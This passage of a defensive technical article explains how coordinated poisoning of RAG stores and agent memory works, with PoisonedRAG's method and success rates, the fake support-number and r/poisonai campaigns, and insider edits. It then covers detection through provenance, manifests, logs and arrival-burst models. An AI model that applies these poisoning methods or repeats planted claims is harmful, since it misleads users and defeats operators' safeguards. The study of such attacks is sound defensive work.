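# Detecting coordinated poisoning of AI knowledge bases from metadata

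## What coordinated poisoning is and what metadata can show

Many AI systems answer questions from text that strangers wrote, such as web pages, encyclopedia articles, forum posts and notes saved from earlier conversations. A knowledge base is any collection of text that an AI system learns or answers from. Coordinated poisoning means planting two or more documents in a knowledge base that work together to make the system give an answer the attacker chose. Each document can look ordinary, so some researchers examine the metadata instead of the wording. Metadata is the facts about a document other than its text, such as when it arrived, who added it and what it links to. The methods come largely from older work on fake accounts, which are often easier to detect as a group acting together than one at a time.

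### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model is limited to the information in its training text, which ends at a cutoff date, and it can generate fluent but false text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces both problems by fetching relevant text when someone asks a question.

The operator of such a system first cuts every document into passages. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cut a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words and ended up with 21,015,324 of them. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When a question Q arrives, the system embeds it too and gives every passage T a score:

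S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages (sometimes the same network), and Sim measures closeness, usually as the dot product of the two lists or the cosine of the angle between them. The k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. A common choice is k = 5.

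The score depends only on the words of the passage, so this basic design gives a page that has been online for ten years no advantage over one that a stranger posted last night.

### Who can write to a knowledge base

The writer of a document is the account, website, feed or program that added it to the knowledge base. Who can add documents depends on the kind of collection.

How easily an attacker can add to a retrieval store, the collection of documents behind a RAG system, depends on the store's sources. If it draws on Wikipedia, an attacker can edit articles. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. If it draws on the web, an attacker can post fake news or set up a site. A company's private store is closed to the public, but an employee can still add to it.

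Training corpora, the text a model learns from, include huge numbers of web pages, so anyone with a website or a forum account may end up contributing. A document's effect is harder to trace in training than in retrieval, because the document changes the model's parameters and never appears in a prompt that someone could inspect afterwards.

An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, may also keep a long-term memory of notes and past experience. The agent's software writes to this memory, but much of the content comes from users, web pages and other outside sources. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in agent memory and so change what the agent later retrieves, plans or does. A log that names only the agent as writer would not help identify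 planted records, because every record would carry the same name.

### Five passages among millions

*PoisonedRAG* is where most work on planted documents starts. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer, for instance "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can only add text to the knowledge base, and cannot read its contents or query the model that uses it.

A planted passage must score high enough to enter the top-k and then lead the model to the false answer. Zou and colleagues built each passage from two pieces, one for each requirement. They asked GPT-4 for a text of about 30 words that would support the false answer, tested it by giving it to a model as the only context, and asked again if the model did not give that answer. Two or three attempts were usually enough. They then put the target question, word for word, in front of this text so that the passage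 would closely match the question and score high. An attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can also tune the opening words to raise the score further.

Zou and colleagues planted five such passages for each of 100 questions per dataset and measured the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gave the attacker's answer. When the system used Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the rate was 97 percent in a store of 2,681,468 clean passages, 99 percent in one of 5,233,329 and 91 percent in one of 8,841,823. In the smallest store, the rate fell to 3 percent when they planted only the question. It fell to 69 percent when they planted only the GPT-4 text, because those passages filled only about half of the top five places, compared with 96 percent for passages containing both.

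The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question and chose questions with short factual answers. But the attack still succeeded 87 percent of the time, down from 97, when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions before retrieval. It worked less often against a multi-step agent, with success rates between 52 and 72 percent.

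The underlying arithmetic does not depend on the model at all. Suppose a store holds d clean passages, an attacker adds m, and all m reach the top-k. The attacker's share of the store is m/(d + m), and the attacker's share of what the model receives is m/k. Dividing the second by the first gives (d + m)/k. For the smallest of the three stores, with m = 3 and k = 5:

| | Planted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
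| Store | 3 | 2,681,471 | about 0.00011% |
| Top-5 | 3 | 5 | 60% |

Retrieval has multiplied the attacker's share of passages by about 536,000. A larger store offers no protection, because it reduces the attacker's share of the store but not of the passages retrieved. In the Wikipedia store of 21 million passages, three planted ones are one in seven million of the total but still three of the five retrieved. Zou and colleagues planted five per question there and measured success rates of 94 to 100 percent without knowledge of the retriever. A campaign against 100 questions, with five passages each, would make up less than 0.02 percent of even the smallest store, so a random audit of a few thousand passages would probably miss it.

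A majority of the top-k passages is more than k/2, which means three when k is 5, six when k is 10, and eleven when k is 20. Zou and colleagues found that success rose with the number of planted passages up to k, and that it fell when they raised k beyond the number planted. An operator who passes more passages to the model therefore makes the attacker produce more documents, which gives a detector more evidence to examine. This reasoning applies only to retrieval, because training has no top-k. How many documents it takes to sway a model through its training corpus is a separate empirical question.

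### Why checking documents one at a time fails

An obvious defence is to inspect each document as it comes in and reject the odd ones. Zou and colleagues tried this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which runs high for garbled or machine-optimised strings. It did not separate the two groups. GPT-4 had written most of each planted passage and the rest was a normal question, so any threshold that caught most of the planted passages also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones. (The evidence is softer than it looks. The paper names cl100k_base as the scoring model, and that is a tokenizer, a tool that cuts text into units and predicts nothing.)

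They also removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if one character changes. The success rates stayed the same to the last digit because GPT-4 had phrased the false claim differently each time, so no two passages matched. Yet in the simplest version of the attack, all five passages for a question open with the same sentence. This repetition is obvious when the passages are side by side, but someone reading only one would just see a slightly stilted paragraph.

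Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works on RAG security and found that recent poisoned text is fluent, easy to retrieve and similar to the text around it, whereas many defences still look for something abnormal. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 study attacks that begin by corrupting the store. Of 56 mainly about defences, only four study defences that act on the store, and most of the rest cover defences that act at retrieval or later, or that protect private data. These counts reflect where researchers have been working and are weak evidence of how often real attackers do any of this. Xu and colleagues recommend basing defences on provenance (records of where a text came from), on behaviour across many questions, or on a passage's causal influence on the answer.

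Another defence is to trust agreement among passages. If four of five passages name one person as chief executive and the fifth names someone else, a system can go with the four. Several published methods take this approach. ReliabilityRAG looks for a consistent majority among the retrieved passages. RobustRAG processes each passage in isolation and then combines the results, with a guarantee that holds only while the honest evidence outweighs the malicious. If three of the top five passages are planted, that condition fails, and a majority rule helps the attacker by discarding the two honest passages as outliers.

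Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose each of three unconnected websites has a one in ten chance of making a particular mistake. The chance that all three make it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. If one careless person writes all three sites, the chance is one in ten. If that person is lying, all three are certain to contain the false claim. Majority rules usually count documents when they should count independent writers.

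### Sybils and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, which guard against failure by spreading a task over several machines. This protection fails if one machine poses as several. John Douceur described the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), where a Sybil is one of several false identities run by a single actor. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about each participant's resources. The open web has no such authority. Most accounts are free, and a new domain name costs a few dollars.

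Social media companies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts or sites that act together while hiding that they do. The description also fits the network of fake local news sites that came to light in 2026. Facebook popularised the term in 2018 as a reason for removing networks of accounts because of how they behaved, whether or not their posts were true. It covers cases that the idea of a Sybil leaves out, such as accounts run by a paid staff of fifty real people.

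The practice of judging a group by its behaviour rather than by the truth of each post also applies to knowledge bases. A program that screens millions of documents cannot check every claim in them, but it can compare their dates and writers.

### Two campaigns from 2026

The Dark Sourcery campaign puts fake customer-service numbers where AI systems will find them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social media. The scammers write the phone numbers with emojis and unusual Unicode characters to get past filters, but AI systems still treat them as reliable information. Someone who asks a chatbot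 how to cancel a flight may then reach a polite call centre that charges far more than the airline does. Lasker attributes part of the effect to the number being "corroborated by multiple sources", so agreement among false sources can mislead customers just as it misleads algorithms that use majority rules. Taking posts down helps little because AI systems continue to draw on archived copies.

Google told the researchers that its bug bounty programme did not cover misleading AI output. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The scammers targeted 374 brands, but there is no figure for how often a chatbot passed on a false number. Others have independently confirmed the technique. Gizmodo had covered a similar finding by the security company Aurascape in December 2025, and Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* documents false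 support numbers for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App in PDF files on compromised websites, including government and school sites. Search engines' AI features repeated some of these numbers as genuine.

The choice of hosts is a problem for any defence that trusts a document because of its domain, since a university's genuine address makes a poisoned page look trustworthy. More useful signals would be many support pages suddenly appearing on sites that never had any, or the same support number appearing on otherwise unconnected hosts.

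The other campaign took place in public. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community, write false stories in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the community started in January and had 46,000 followers in August. One false story was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after the vice president bit him, and for a time the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo gave this as fact. One post cited an article written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet. According to Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, a Russian trade-press report, it took fake posts, screenshots and a sham website together to make the story succeed. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blames the error partly on the coordinated attack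 and partly on the AI for combining its sources poorly.

Reddit matters here because it is among the sources AI chatbots cite most often, according to company executives and outside studies cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it uses AI to detect "subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", but that it has taken no action against r/poisonai, which it regards as clearly satire. That is reasonable for a discussion site, but operators of knowledge bases still have to deal with the posts. Searching for Sybils would probably not help either, since the members appear to be many real people acting openly. However, their posts appear in the same community within a few weeks and make the same very unusual claim.

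### What several documents can give away

Both cases fit a testable hypothesis that a campaign needs several documents and that making them leaves traces a single document lacks. The attackers have to create accounts or break into sites, produce the texts and get them into the knowledge base, often in a hurry and with the same tools. This may leave a structural signal, a pattern across several documents that a program can measure without judging whether any of them is true. Examples are a burst of new documents on one topic, a group of writers who always post within minutes of each other, or a ring of sites that cite only one another.

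The hypothesis can fail in more than one way. *PoisonedRAG* needed several passages for its best results, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that uses one per question, and a single document forms no pattern. A patient attacker can also spread the work over months and across visibly unconnected writers. Legitimate activity leaves similar traces too. After an airline announces a strike, hundreds of pages appear within the hour, many of them linking to the same press release. A structural signal can show that documents belong together, but it takes further evidence to determine whether the reason is malicious.

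The signals also differ in how much control an attacker has over them. Arrival time, writer, source and links are metadata in the strict sense, and rewording a document changes none of them. The operator can record some of them, especially arrival time, without relying on anything the attacker supplies. By contrast, the attacker supplies the publication date printed on the page.

The encoder computes a passage's position in embedding space from its text, so an attacker can change the position by rewriting the passage, and position is not metadata in that sense. It still belongs with the structural signals, because a program can measure the distance between two passages without judging whether either is correct. The attacker can also move a planted passage only so far, because the retriever will not pick it unless it lies close to the target question. Passages that all lie close to one question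 cannot lie very far from each other. Legitimate passages on the same subject also lie close to the question, and there may be thousands of them if the question is popular.

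## Recording metadata an attacker cannot easily forge

An operator can compare the dates and writers of documents only if the system recorded them, and some of this information is permanently lost unless the system records it when a document arrives. For example, if a knowledge base accepts a passage without recording which account uploaded it, no later analysis can group that passage with the account's other uploads.

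Nine metadata fields cover most of what the later tests need. Three of them apply mainly to automated systems. An ingestion batch is the set of documents the software loaded in one run. A session is the conversation or task during which an agent saved a note. A parent document is a text that software used to make another text, such as a web page it summarized. The costs below are rough and vary with the system.

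| Field | Who supplies it | What forging it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The operator's login system, or the document's byline if nobody logs in | Nothing for a byline; a free account on an open site; a stolen password or key for a closed store |
| First-seen time | The operator's clock | Backdating needs access to the log; planting early costs only patience |
| Claimed publication date | The document | Nothing |
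| Source | The crawler, from the address it fetched | A few dollars for a new domain; a break-in to use someone else's |
| Domain registration date | The domain registry | The price of an older domain |
| Ingestion batch | The operator's software | Access to that software, though anyone can spread uploads over several batches |
| Session | The agent's software | Access to that software, though a user can open many sessions |
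| Parent document | The software that made the summary or copy | Nothing if the software leaves the field blank; otherwise access to the software |
| Content hash | The operator's software, from the text | One changed character gives a new hash; matching another document's hash is infeasible |

### Claimed and observed metadata

Claimed metadata, such as a byline or a printed date, comes from the writer. Observed metadata comes from the operator's own measurements or from a third party the writer does not control. An attacker can set a claimed date to anything, but changing an observed date takes money, time or a break-in. Storing both is useful because a contradiction between them can itself be a sign of poisoning.

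The Alaska Navigator, for example, calls itself "independent news covering the Last Frontier", but One Nation, a political group that works with the Senate Republicans' main fundraising committee, controls it and at least five similar sites in other states. According to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, the registration record for its domain dates from March 20, 2026, yet the site carried an article dated January 2026. The page's source code showed that the article came from FakerPress, a tool for filling websites with dummy content. The false date made the site look more established than it was. One Nation promoted its sites to voters through Meta advertisements, and there is no sign that it was trying to influence AI systems. However, a retrieval system that relied on printed dates would have accepted the January date.

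A program can catch this case by flagging any page whose claimed publication date is earlier than its domain's registration date. On its own, this rule would also flag many honest pages. Newspapers move their archives to new domains, and a library may post a scanned report from 1950 on a ten-year-old site. The mismatch is more suspicious on a site that presents itself as an established news outlet, or when several apparently unrelated sites show it at once. A careful attacker can avoid the mismatch by printing the true date.

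Even a single record can mix claimed and observed facts. Science Feedback's *Slay News’ Frank Bergman isn’t a real person* describes a misinformation site with an invented author and an address that suggested it was based in America. The public registration record for its domain placed the owner in East Sussex, England, and the contradiction helped the investigators. But domain owners supply their own names and addresses, so those details are still claims, and only the registration date comes from the registry.

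First-seen time proves that a document existed by a certain moment, but not that it was new then, because a page may have been online for years before a crawler found it. Also, if the log keeps only one first-seen time per web address, text that an attacker inserts into an old page will appear to be as old as the page. Recording a time for each content hash avoids this, because the altered text gets its own first-seen time.

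### How signed provenance works

The login system and the clock tell an operator about the last step of a document's journey. A digital signature can extend that knowledge back to the publisher. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, adapts the idea from software security, where companies sign programs so that customers can detect tampering, and applies it to government RAG systems. Each document d carries an attestation with six parts:

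A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩

1. The publisher's software strips out invisible characters and hidden text, then computes a hash h of what remains.
2. It joins h to the source's name s and the time t, and signs the result with the publisher's private key. The signature is σ.
3. The attestation also includes a fingerprint k of the key and a trust tier τ, which runs from 1.0 for sources such as the Federal Register to 0.1 for unsigned material.
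4. When the document arrives, the operator's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. The software rejects the document if the text has changed or if someone signed it without the private key.
5. At retrieval, the system multiplies a passage's similarity score by τ raised to a power α that the operator chooses.

With α = 1, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a tier of 0.3 scores 0.27. A Federal Register passage with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.5 and ranks above it. The signature covers h, s and t but not the tier, so an operator should look up the tier from the signed source name and ignore any tier that arrives with the document.

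Patil tested the design on 500 Wikipedia passages with 63 planted documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 8 to 13 percent of questions. The rates are low, probably because no group of attacks had more than 20 planted documents for the 200 questions. The signature check alone reduced success to zero for outsiders, for forgers and for attackers who hid text inside files.

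These results concern only the scheme's logic, since the experiment simulated the signatures with a simpler shared-secret method. Most government documents are still unsigned, though the Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register. The design includes weaker grades of evidence for unsigned documents, but Patil has not yet built this part. For example, a document fetched over a verified connection to an official address could reach a trust score of at most 0.5, and one whose hash the operator recorded on arrival could reach 0.6.

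Patil argues that if a share p of the store carries valid signatures, an attacker who cannot sign succeeds at most (1 − p) times as often as before. This theoretical bound treats success as proportional to the unsigned share of the store, but in experiments by Zou and colleagues, five passages among millions were usually enough for an attack to succeed. If outsiders can still write to an unsigned one percent, they may do almost as well as before. The bound is reassuring only when p = 1 and nothing unsigned can enter.

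### Insiders and captured sources

A signature shows that someone signed a document with a particular key, but not that the text is true or that the signer was the key's rightful holder. In Patil's test, insiders with valid credentials succeeded on 8 percent of questions, and on 11 percent when they also tailored their documents to the defence. Both rates were the same without the defence.

The full version of RAGShield adds a check that compares the embedding of each new document with those of documents already in the store. With this check, no insider attack succeeded (the 95 percent confidence interval runs up to 1.9 percent). But it examined only new documents. When insiders replaced 20 existing documents with copies in which one number had changed, such as 1788 to 1789, they succeeded on 17.5 percent of questions. The old and new versions had an average similarity of 0.9964, too high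 for embeddings to be much use in telling them apart.

Patil recommends recording every document's hash at the start, which would expose such edits, and requiring a new signature for every change. These measures would stop someone who can alter files but not sign them. An employee whose job is to approve changes could still approve a false one, although the log would record which account approved it.

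Outsiders can reach the same position by taking over a trusted source. The scammers in the Dark Sourcery campaign posted on genuine government and university websites, and a site that automatically signed everything it published would have signed their pages too. An attacker can also buy a domain whose registration has lapsed and alter pages that a training corpus already lists. In all these cases the signature check passes, so a detector has to look for unusual behaviour by the trusted writer.

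### A manifest for building regulations

Operators who cannot get signatures from publishers can keep their own list of approved files. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested such a list on official guidance to the UK building regulations. The list, called a manifest, held the name, source and SHA-256 hash of every approved document.

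LightRAG, the system in the study, stores each document as text passages and as a graph. A language model builds the graph by extracting entities (such as a type of staircase) and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. When a user asks a question, LightRAG adds both passages and descriptions to the prompt. The filter gave passages from the manifest a trust score of 2 and all others a score of −1, which ranked the others so low that they never reached the prompt.

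He planted documents targeting 72 questions and asked each question three times. The filter reduced the attack success rate from 15.7 to 2.3 percent and raised the share of correct answers from 42 to 86 percent, without causing the system to refuse any of the questions. In a run with two further defences, none of the 2,876 passages the model received came from the 360 planted documents.

But the model cited no planted passage in any of the five failures (2.3 percent of 216 answers). In a later run, he captured the full prompt for two similar failures, three times each, and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time. LightRAG had written those descriptions when it indexed the planted documents, merging material from several sources without recording which document contributed what, so the filter had no source information to check.

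A second experiment shows the same leak with a genuine document. He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment and 16 with the amendment on the manifest. When the amendment was in the store but missing from the manifest, the filter withheld every passage, yet the system still answered 17 correctly. In 14 of the 16 cases where He could trace the amendment's wording, it had come through the graph descriptions. A filter that worked as intended would presumably have brought the score back down towards 3, so the filter seemed harmless to honest users because of the same leak that let the poison through.

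The filter could not tell the genuine amendment from a planted document because both were new and unregistered, and it did not examine their contents. This matters in a field where users most need the latest rules and an attacker can present a false rule as an update. In three further cases without the defence, He planted fake amendment notices, and all 18 answers repeated the fake value and described it as superseding the original. Someone has to check with the issuing body before a new document joins the manifest, and He recommends doing this before indexing, while there are no descriptions to clean up.

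### How an upload loses its origin

Agent memory makes derived text much more common. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four routes into memory: a user's instruction, a summary of a conversation, an observation of the agent's surroundings, and a memory shared by another agent. In three of the four, software may rewrite the material before storing it, which can remove the original writer's name.

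Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in a simulated company where three agents prepared reports from one shared store. The attacker uploads a document that looks like a compliance policy and requires customer identification numbers in every report, which real policy forbids. Safety classifiers don't flag it. The store then saves the text without labeling it as external. Ahad and colleagues say three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) also omit this label by default. In a later session, an agent retrieves the document alongside genuine policies, treats it as company policy and includes the numbers. The finished reports go back into the store, where they can reinforce the false rule.

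Anyone investigating will see an agent breaking the rules and no sign of an attack. An existing tool for diagnosing agent failures attributed the failure to the model in all 64 confirmed cases, a mistake that Ahad and colleagues call the Misattribution Gap. If a company retrained its model in response, the poisoned document would still be in place and the problem would recur.

Where the system kept the label mattered a great deal. FIDES, an earlier defence, labelled outside text as untrusted but kept the label only until the session ended. It lost the label in 101 of 110 test cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Ahad and colleagues instead wrote the label into the store's metadata at upload, and had the software strip any outside document it retrieved of instructions about which data to include. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. The label was only half of that defence, and an attacker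 might evade the other half, the removal of instructions, by rewording them.

Summaries are harder to label correctly, because when an agent summarises an outside document and saves the result, the store may mark the summary as the company's own work. The parent field exists for this situation. Patil gives combined text the label of its least trusted part, and a memory system could apply the same rule to summaries. But an agent that reads the web every day would soon fill its memory with low-trust notes, and the label would do little to distinguish one note from another. A link to the exact parent is more useful to a detector, which can use it to check whether ten notes came from ten pages or from one.

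Some memory systems already keep part of this history. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records the agent that created each memory, the protocol it used, its trust score at the time and every later change with a timestamp. An operator would still need to add the user or web page each memory came from.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a label achieves by itself. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system whose store recorded third-party statements as claims, with no other protection, never asserted a planted claim in 42 trials. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) compared showing labels to the model with having the surrounding software enforce them. Showing them was nearly enough for four commercially hosted models but clearly insufficient for a fifth and for one open-weight model. This matters less for detection, because a program can group documents by their labels whether or not the labels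 affect the model's output.

The log has to cover reads as well as writes. Some agents search their memory by calling a tool, which leaves an entry in the log. In other designs, the framework selects relevant memories and inserts them into the prompt without a tool call. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, points out that any detector relying only on tool calls then cannot determine where the agent got its information. This can be fixed now because common software monitoring standards already define a log entry for retrieval. If that entry includes passage identifiers, an investigator can trace a wrong answer to the passage behind it, then to the writer and everything else that writer added. The same records make it possible to revoke a whole source later.

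### What existing systems record

Public web crawls record more metadata than many of their users keep. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose archives feed many training corpora, stores each page with its address, the time of capture, the server's network address and a hash of the content. It has no dependable record of who wrote the page, because a crawler collects only what the page displays. The widely used C4 corpus, which is built from Common Crawl, keeps only the text, the web address and a timestamp.

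Wikipedia keeps unusually good records of each revision, including its editor, time, hash and a pointer to the previous revision. But the standard download contains only the latest revision of each article, which may be by a bot that only corrected punctuation. To find out who added a particular sentence, an operator needs the full edit history.

Commercial cloud services split the information between logs. In Amazon's Bedrock service, the ingestion log records the loading job, the data source, the document's identifier and address, the time, and whether the job added or deleted the document. Customers have to switch this log on, and AWS's *Observability for managed knowledge bases* lists no field for the uploader or a content hash. A separate service, CloudTrail, records who made a request, when, and from which network address. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classes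 retrieval from a knowledge base as a "data event", which CloudTrail leaves out by default and charges extra to record, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. An operator who accepts the defaults therefore has no CloudTrail record of which questions drew on the store. To link a document to its uploader, the operator would have to combine the two logs, and often a third from the storage service that held the original file.

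Security companies already sell alerts based on these records. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base or RAG Data Source Tampering* runs every five minutes and raises an alert the first time an identity adds or deletes documents or changes a data source. Elastic warns that direct additions and deletions of documents are also data events, so with default settings the rule misses what it calls "the primary poisoning vector". Elastic also expects false alarms from routine maintenance and automated deployments. Palo Alto Networks' *Unusual AI Knowledge Base Modification* similarly monitors Amazon's and Google's audit logs. It uses 30 days of activity to identify who normally accesses a knowledge base and flags other identities. The alert has low severity, rising to medium if the identity adds a new type of data source.

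Neither company gives a detection rate. The rules would be most useful against a stolen account that had never touched the knowledge base before, and they would probably miss an insider who updates it every week. The rules also treat each change as a separate event and don't compare documents. They check the identity of whoever started the loading job, who may have nothing to do with the text. For example, a nightly crawl of a public website always runs under the same service account, so if a stranger edits a page on that site, the edit enters the knowledge base that night without triggering either rule.

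## Testing for arrival bursts and writers acting in step

The simplest way to compare documents is to count how many arrive on each topic in each time window and look for counts that the topic's normal rate doesn't explain. An operator can do this if the log holds a first-seen time for every document and software has sorted the documents by topic.

### Counting arrivals

The usual baseline is the Poisson distribution. It gives the probability of seeing x documents in a window if they arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate λ:

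P(X = x) = e^(−λ) λ^x / x!

Suppose a topic normally gets four documents a day and one day gets 12. With λ = 4, the probability of 12 or more documents in a day is about 0.0009, so chance alone would produce such a day about once in three years for a single topic. But an operator watching 10,000 such topics should expect about nine false alarms a day without any attack. Raising the threshold to 14 documents brings that below one a day.

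A higher threshold also misses small campaigns. Zou and colleagues needed only five planted passages per question, and five extra documents would bring this topic from four to nine. Counts of nine or more occur by chance on about 2 percent of days, so more than 200 of the 10,000 topics would look just as suspicious on a typical day. For a topic that normally gets one document a month, the chance of five in a day is about three in ten billion. Burst tests are therefore most useful on quiet topics, such as a small airline's refund policy, and nearly useless for detecting a handful of planted documents on a busy one.

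Even these figures are too optimistic, because documents do not arrive independently. One press release can lead to dozens of articles, and a crawler that discovers an old website may load ten years of its pages in an afternoon. Under the Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, which is 4 for this topic, so the standard deviation is 2 and a count of 12 is four standard deviations above the mean. If the variance in the log is 20 instead, the standard deviation is about 4.5 and the same count is only 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

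The negative binomial distribution is a common replacement that lets the variance exceed the mean. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 20, the probability of 12 or more documents is about 0.069. The 10,000 topics would then produce nearly 700 false alarms a day, and the operator would have to raise the threshold from 12 to 31 to get back to about ten. So an operator needs to measure the variance of each topic, or at least each kind of topic, before trusting any burst alarm.

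### Kleinberg's burst model

Fixed windows can also miss a campaign that crosses a boundary. One that runs from eleven at night to one in the morning is split between two days, and neither day's count may be high enough to stand out. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, avoided windows by modelling the gaps between arrivals. He noticed that simple rules about short gaps find many spurious bursts and break long ones into fragments.

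His basic model imagines a source that switches between a slow state and a fast one. In a state with rate α, the gap x before the next document has the probability density f(x) = αe^(−αx). Between documents, the source changes state with some small probability p. Given the real gaps x₁ to xₙ, a program looks for the sequence of states with the lowest cost:

cost = b ln((1 − p)/p) − Σ ln f_t(x_t)

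Here b is the number of times the state changes, and f_t is the density for the state assigned to gap t. The b term adds a penalty for each change, and the sum grows when the assigned states fit the gaps badly. A burst is a stretch of gaps that the state sequence with the lowest total assigns to the fast state.

With a slow rate of 4 documents a day, a fast rate of 12, and p = 0.01, each change of state carries a penalty of ln 99, or about 4.6, so the penalty for entering and leaving a burst is 9.2. A two-hour gap fits the fast state better than the slow one by about 0.43 in log-likelihood. It takes 22 such gaps in a row, nearly two days, to offset the penalty, so a single day with 12 evenly spaced documents does not count as a burst. Eleven documents half an hour apart do count, because each of their ten gaps contributes about 0.93, for a total of 9.3.

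Kleinberg's full model has an unlimited number of states, each with an arrival rate s times that of the state below. The model applies a penalty of γ ln n for each level it moves up and none for moving down. Here n is the number of gaps between arrivals in the stream, and γ is a setting the operator chooses. The levels produce nested bursts, such as a busy week that contains an even busier afternoon.

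The same formula gives the smallest burst the model can detect. Each level saves at most ln s per gap, so a burst with g gaps can register only if g ln s is greater than γ ln n. With the settings Kleinberg used to analyse his e-mail (s = 2 and γ = 1), a burst in a topic of 1,000 gaps needs at least ten gaps. Five planted documents have only four gaps between them, so they would not register even if they arrived in the same minute. Lowering γ to 0.3 would make them detectable, but the model would also detect many harmless bursts.

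Kleinberg tried the model on 34,344 messages he had sent or received between 1997 and 2001. Messages containing "ITR", the name of a funding programme, formed bursts before the deadlines for a letter of intent and a preliminary proposal. There was no burst at the deadline for full proposals in the large-grant category, because his group had dropped out by then. The results fit events he remembered, but he did not measure how often the method raises false alarms.

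A variant of the model suits knowledge bases that load documents in nightly batches. It compares a topic's share of each batch with its overall share, so a large batch does not make every topic look busy. Kleinberg used it on the titles of computer science conference papers. It correctly detected bursts of "data" and "base" in the 1970s, but they occurred in large part because many authors still wrote "database" as two words.

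### Bursts of fake reviews

Fake reviews in online shops are an older version of the poisoning problem. One fake review barely changes a product's average rating, so spammers post several, often within a short time. A popular television advertisement can also bring a sudden rush of honest reviews.

Xie and colleagues (2012) studied reviewers who write a single review and never return. Such accounts have no history to examine, so the method tracked each shop's average rating, number of reviews and share of reviews from one-time reviewers over time. A simultaneous jump in all three is more suspicious than a jump in the number of reviews alone. An operator of a knowledge base could likewise track how many documents arrive on a topic and how many come from writers who are new to the log. In place of the average rating, the operator could track the share of documents that support one particular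 answer, which a program can measure without deciding whether that answer is true.

*Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) studies Amazon reviewers with more than one review. Its program divides the time between a product's first and last reviews into two-week bins, smooths the counts into a curve and finds the peaks. It discards peaks in bins with fewer reviews than average, then widens each remaining peak for as long as the neighbouring bins stay above average.

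Fei and colleagues assumed that the reviewers in one burst tend to be of the same kind, either mostly spammers or mostly genuine customers. They did not treat a burst itself as proof of spam, since a burst only has to be above average. The program links every pair of reviewers who appear in the same burst and gives each reviewer a starting estimate based on how many of their reviews lack Amazon's "verified purchase" mark. It then repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the reviewer's neighbours. In the example settings, a spammer's neighbour is a spammer with weight 0.4, a genuine reviewer with weight 0.25 and a mixture of the two with weight 0.35. The program also uses other features, such as how far a reviewer's ratings differ from everyone else's and how similar the reviews are to each other.

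The method did better than strong baselines, both when human experts judged the results and in an automatic test. For the automatic test, Fei and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the supposed spammers' reviews from the others by their text, which the detector had barely used. If the classifier succeeds, the two groups write differently, but this doesn't show that one group is lying, and Amazon had no list of confirmed fakes to check against.

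The timing data could only show which reviewers belonged together, so purchase records helped to determine whether a group was honest. Most knowledge bases have no evidence as good as a purchase record, although a publisher's signature or a writer's long record of accurate documents could help in a similar way.

### CopyCatch and lockstep behaviour

A burst on one topic is weak evidence, but it becomes stronger if the same writers also appear together in bursts on other topics. Facebook built a detector on this principle to find fake Likes on Pages, the profiles of companies and other organisations. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes the detector, which uses only the user, the Page and the time of each Like.

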